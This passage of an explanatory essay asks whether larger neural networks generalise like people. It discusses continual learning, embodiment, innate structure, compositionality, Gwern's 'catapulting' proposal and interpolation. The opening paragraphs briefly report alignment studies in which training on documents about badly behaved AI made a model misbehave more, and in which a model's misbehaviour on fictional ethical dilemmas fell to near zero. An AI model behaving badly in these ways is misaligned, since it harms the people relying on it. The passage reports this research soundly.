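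OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a similar problem with midtraining, a stage between pretraining and later training. Training on documents about badly behaved AI made a model behave worse in settings similar to those in the documents. This effect tended to disappear after reasoning training and didn't extend to more realistic conversations and tasks. Documents about well-behaved AI also made little difference in the realistic tests. These results are early, and the realistic tests covered only one model.

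Changing a model's training can make it generalise better without making it larger. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. This supports the idea that the content of training is a large part of why models generalise poorly. Size or pretraining quality may still matter, since Anthropic's larger models misbehaved less than its smaller ones after the same later training.

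### Learning that stops

People keep learning at work, while a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Sutskever's remark that people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. Sutskever imagines a superintelligent 15-year-old who knows very little but is an excellent and eager student.

On this view, a larger model would start with more knowledge but still repeat its mistakes. The Go program KataGo, for example, kept losing to much the same trick. A strong human player would probably have changed tactics after a few defeats, but KataGo's network couldn't learn from them.

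Continued learning can't explain every kind of robustness, though. People recognise the panda in the altered photograph immediately, with no time to learn anything new.

*Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, an online essay, collects ten reasons to doubt that scaling up language models will produce general intelligence. It treats catastrophic forgetting as the main obstacle to continued learning. According to the essay, a solution probably exists but requires a new idea.

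Studies disagree about how model size affects catastrophic forgetting, so Gwern's claim that it doesn't happen in large pretrained models is too strong. He also describes dynamic evaluation, in which software trains a model a little further on each input as it works. This can raise a small model to the level of a much larger one, so continued learning may partly substitute for size.

### Lack of a body

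Networks may lack common sense because they have no physical experience, such as dropping a cup or tripping over a step. Gwern mentions David, a boy who grew up in a sterile isolator and had profoundly mistaken beliefs about the world outside. If such experience is essential, a model trained on text should remain poor at physical tasks however large it gets.

Results with robots mostly contradict this. Gwern reports that training on robot data, as DeepMind did with its 2022 system Gato, has not improved performance on other tasks, while robot-control systems have improved greatly by using networks pretrained on text. Claude Fable 5.2's results with a simulated robot support the same conclusion.

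A body might still help by supplying better data. A person who turns a cup around sees it from many angles and knows it is the same cup. If that is the benefit, a network could get much of it from video instead.

### What evolution supplies

A newborn's brain already has structure shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution. If that structure explains why people learn so well, a larger network without it should need far more data to catch up.

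Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, tested something close to this. They trained over 600 image classifiers of different designs and sizes and compared them with the part of the primate brain that recognises objects. They measured how well activity inside each network predicted the responses of neurons in four visual areas to the same pictures, and how closely the network's pattern of confusions between objects matched that of primates.

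Some of the designs were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture. These resembled the primate visual system fairly well even before training. Transformers, which have less built-in structure, resembled it less at first and needed more pictures. The gap narrowed as training data increased, so built-in structure mainly reduced the amount of data needed.

Increasing scale had very different effects on behaviour and on neural activity. If *C* is training compute in units of 10^13 operations, the best-fitting curves were

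$$S_{\text{behaviour}} = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06} \qquad\qquad S_{\text{neural}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16}$$

where a score of 1 is a perfect match. Going from 10^20 to 10^23 operations would raise the behavioural score from 0.47 to 0.65, but the neural score only from 0.44 to 0.47. With unlimited compute, the behavioural score would approach 1 while the neural score would stop at 0.48. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the scales they tested.

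Extra data improved the match to the brain more than extra parameters did. With ten times as much compute, the best match is estimated to come from using about five times as much data and a network only twice as large. Within one family of networks, the larger ones needed many more pictures to reach the same match. This doesn't contradict the rule that larger networks learn more from each example, because that rule is about loss rather than resemblance to a brain.

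The networks' mistakes kept becoming more primate-like after their internal activity had stopped doing so. Training without labels didn't remove this limit on the similarity of their internal activity. So a network may not need to match the brain's internal activity more closely to match its behaviour, at least in recognising ordinary objects. However, the behavioural comparison didn't test attacks.

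There are also reasons to doubt that people owe their flexibility to innate knowledge. Gwern points out that some prey animals can run within hours of birth, whereas a human baby can't crawl for its first 5,000 hours. He adds that researchers have failed to find specialised mental modules built by evolution, and that no learning rule modelled on the brain has beaten backpropagation, the standard method of calculating how to adjust a network's parameters. Evolution might still have given people a better general way of learning that nobody has discovered yet.

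### Rules and special cases

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that anyone who can think of a blue block on a red block can also think of a red block on a blue one. People can also think new thoughts, such as that Alexander the Great never visited a McDonald's. Fodor concluded that thoughts consist of reusable parts, much as sentences consist of words. *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* applies this to AI, suggesting that if networks don't form representations from reusable parts, they may learn a huge number of special cases instead of general rules.

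Suppose a simple network has to copy binary numbers, and all its training examples are odd. Odd numbers end in 1 in binary, so the network may learn that the last digit of its answer is always 1. Given 110, which is 6, it would then answer 111, which is 7. A larger network trained on the same examples would have no more information about even numbers, so it could easily make the same mistake.

The essay uses a similar idea against the argument that better prediction of text will eventually bring every intellectual ability. A lookup table of training text would also get better at prediction as it grew, but nobody would expect it to run a company. Steady improvement therefore doesn't show that a method will reach its goal. For scaling to work in practice, models have to become good enough with a feasible amount of data and compute.

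Some of the essay's evidence is out of date. GPT-3 could play chess but struggled with verbally described mazes of about five locations, which the essay takes as a sign that it had memorised chess positions. Reasoning models now do well at the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. The essay's author also accepts that writing out intermediate steps brings networks closer to working with rules and variables.

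### Would the same argument rule out people?

A critic in the comments on *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* proposed ignoring any argument against networks that would also prove that people aren't intelligent. The critic and the essay's author then applied this test to several of the arguments.

| Argument against scaling | The same argument about people | The author's reply |
|---|---|---|
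| Predicting words isn't science, so a model trained to do it won't become a scientist. | Brains learn to repeat whatever led to food and sex, which isn't science either. | Other animals learn that way too, and they don't do science. |
| Networks are unlikely to build thoughts out of separate, reusable parts. | Signals between neurons don't look as if they could do that either. | The way a system learns matters too, and brains probably learn differently. |
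| GPT-3 could play chess but not solve a maze, so it had only memorised. | People can play chess but can't work out how a protein folds. | A person could do it if the problem were no larger than chess. |
| Networks can't keep learning without forgetting. | People forget things all the time. | People are better at choosing what to remember. |

The critic doubted the last reply, except that people can write things down, and thought a language model could easily do that too.

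The test works well against claims that a network can't be intelligent because of what it is made of, since brains are made of simple parts too. It is less effective against claims about how networks learn. A brain isn't a blank slate that the standard learning algorithm has filled in, so a brain and a network could have similar parts but very different abilities.

This objection fails against the argument from sample efficiency, because that argument implies nothing false about people, who do learn language from a tiny fraction of the text that a model needs. The author eventually makes this the central point. The important measures are how much data a system needs and how well it copes with situations unlike those in the data. A system could be bad at both yet do very well on familiar tasks.

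### Gwern's proposal

Gwern's theory about oversized brains would explain why networks learn special cases while people learn rules. He thinks current training makes networks memorise very efficiently, whereas brains forget most details and keep searching until they find a general solution.

The theory depends on overparameterisation, meaning more parameters than are needed to fit the training data. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned from over 1,000 tokens per parameter. A person with 10^14 synapses who has heard 90 million words has about a million synapses per word. Many of those synapses have nothing to do with language, but the difference is still enormous.

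People have traditionally worried that a network with so many parameters will memorise its examples and learn nothing general. Grokking shows that a network can memorise first and generalise later. In the experiment that gave the phenomenon its name, a small network was trained on some of the possible problems in a simple type of arithmetic. It soon got every training problem right but nearly every other problem wrong. After much more training, it gradually began to solve the others, even though its score on the training problems could hardly improve.

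One cause seems to be weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. The network then in effect minimises

$$\text{training loss} + \lambda \sum_i w_i^2$$

where *w_i* are the weights and λ sets how strongly training penalises large ones. Suppose a memorised solution has weights whose squares add up to 1,000, while for a general rule the total is 200. Both fit the training data perfectly, but if λ is 0.001, the penalty is 1 for memorising and 0.2 for the rule. Further training therefore favours the rule, a bit like replacing the table of a million products with long multiplication.

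Grokking a large language model in this way would cost far too much, because it would first have to fit all its training text and then train for much longer. Gwern proposes a shortcut he calls catapulting. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers would repeatedly raise it very high, which would throw the network out of its current solution, and then lower it so that the network could settle into a new one. Memorised details depend on precise parameter values, so few would survive. A general rule is more likely to survive because many different parameter settings can express it.

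In this theory, size is necessary because a hugely overparameterised network has more smooth paths from one solution to another, so a large step is more likely to reach a useful solution. Gwern also infers from the law of robustness that present networks are about a hundred times too small. But size is not sufficient, since ordinary training would let the same huge network just memorise its training data.

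The theory could explain several odd facts about people. They forget most of their early childhood but keep the language they learned then. Children go through stages in which they make strange new mistakes, much as a network's loss jumps whenever its learning rate rises. Kim Peek, who had an extraordinary memory, reportedly memorised every book his parents read to him before he was two, but as an adult he couldn't explain many common proverbs. Gwern built the theory to fit facts like these, so they are weaker evidence for it than a successful prediction would be.

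A full test would require training a network of perhaps 100 trillion parameters on only about 100 million carefully chosen, varied words. Gwern suggests starting with small models and arithmetic. Researchers would set aside the hardest 0.1 per cent of problems, which a model can't solve with partial tricks, and compare how quickly errors on them fall with scale under catapulting and ordinary training.

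Catapulted models might do worse at first. Suppose their error starts out twice as high but falls in proportion to model size to the power −0.2, while the error of ordinary models falls in proportion to model size to the power −0.1. The catapulted models will catch up when both kinds are 2^10, or 1,024, times larger. Anyone who tested only small models would wrongly conclude that the method had failed. Researchers could also look inside a successful model to check whether it had learned a real method of arithmetic.

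His other suggestion is to catapult a small image classifier and then attack it. He thinks even a small network might resist attack if it found the right solution, and he expects engineers could shrink a large catapulted network afterwards. Size would then help a network find a robust solution but might not be needed to keep it. This would be a different reason to build larger networks from the one in the argument from complexity.

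Gwern rates the proposal "unlikely" and reports that there is essentially no research on training language models with over 10 trillion parameters. He mentions recent work on learning from limited text that got good results with more parameters, many passes through the same data and strong measures against memorising. These results fit the theory, but they would also fit a less ambitious one in which the measures help without any sudden change from memorising to learning rules.

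### Do brains use brute force too?

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein argued in 2020 that brains and artificial networks learn in much the same way. They too think brains are heavily overparameterised, with about 300 million adjustable synapses in each cubic millimetre of cortex. But they think brains use this capacity to fit a dense sample of experience by brute force, without looking for the rules behind it.

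They illustrate the idea with a network of about 180,000 parameters that learned to predict points on a wavy line called a sine curve. Its 10,000 training examples all lay between −5 and 5. It predicted new points in that range almost perfectly but failed outside it, because it had learned to interpolate between examples rather than learning the curve's formula. They then gave it examples from −15 to 15 on a line that followed the sine curve only between −5 and 5. The network fitted the whole line, which the sine formula couldn't have done.

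Interpolation is therefore a good strategy in a complicated world, provided that experience covers that world densely. Hasson and colleagues think our experience does. A person may see thousands of examples of many everyday objects in a year, each from thousands of angles. Face recognition fits their account well. A network trained on 200 million pictures of 8 million people became extremely accurate, but one trained only on Western faces would probably do badly on East Asian ones. People also find it harder to recognise faces from populations they have rarely met.

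*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* supports this view with simulations in which brute-force fitting was a workable way to learn to see. It suggests that a newborn animal learns from how what it sees changes from moment to moment. But the strategy's success in a simulation doesn't show that chicks use it.

If Hasson and colleagues are right, larger models will be less brittle mainly when developers also train them on more varied data. This fits the results for image classifiers, where increasing size helped most when there were enough pictures. Their account fits human reasoning less well. A child who has learned long addition can add numbers longer than any in the textbook, which is not interpolation. Hasson and colleagues accept that people can find rules and apply them to new situations, and that the networks of the time failed badly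 at this. They think this ability grows out of brute-force fitting, but leave open how.

Adversarial examples are a problem for their view even in perception, where it is otherwise most convincing. If brains and networks both interpolate between examples, it isn't clear why a tiny change to a photograph fools a network so much more easily than a brain. The chick study suggests a possible answer. Animals see objects move and turn continuously, while most image classifiers learn from separate photographs. Researchers could test this by training networks of the same size on continuous video and on separate pictures taken from it, then comparing how easily adversarial examples fool them.
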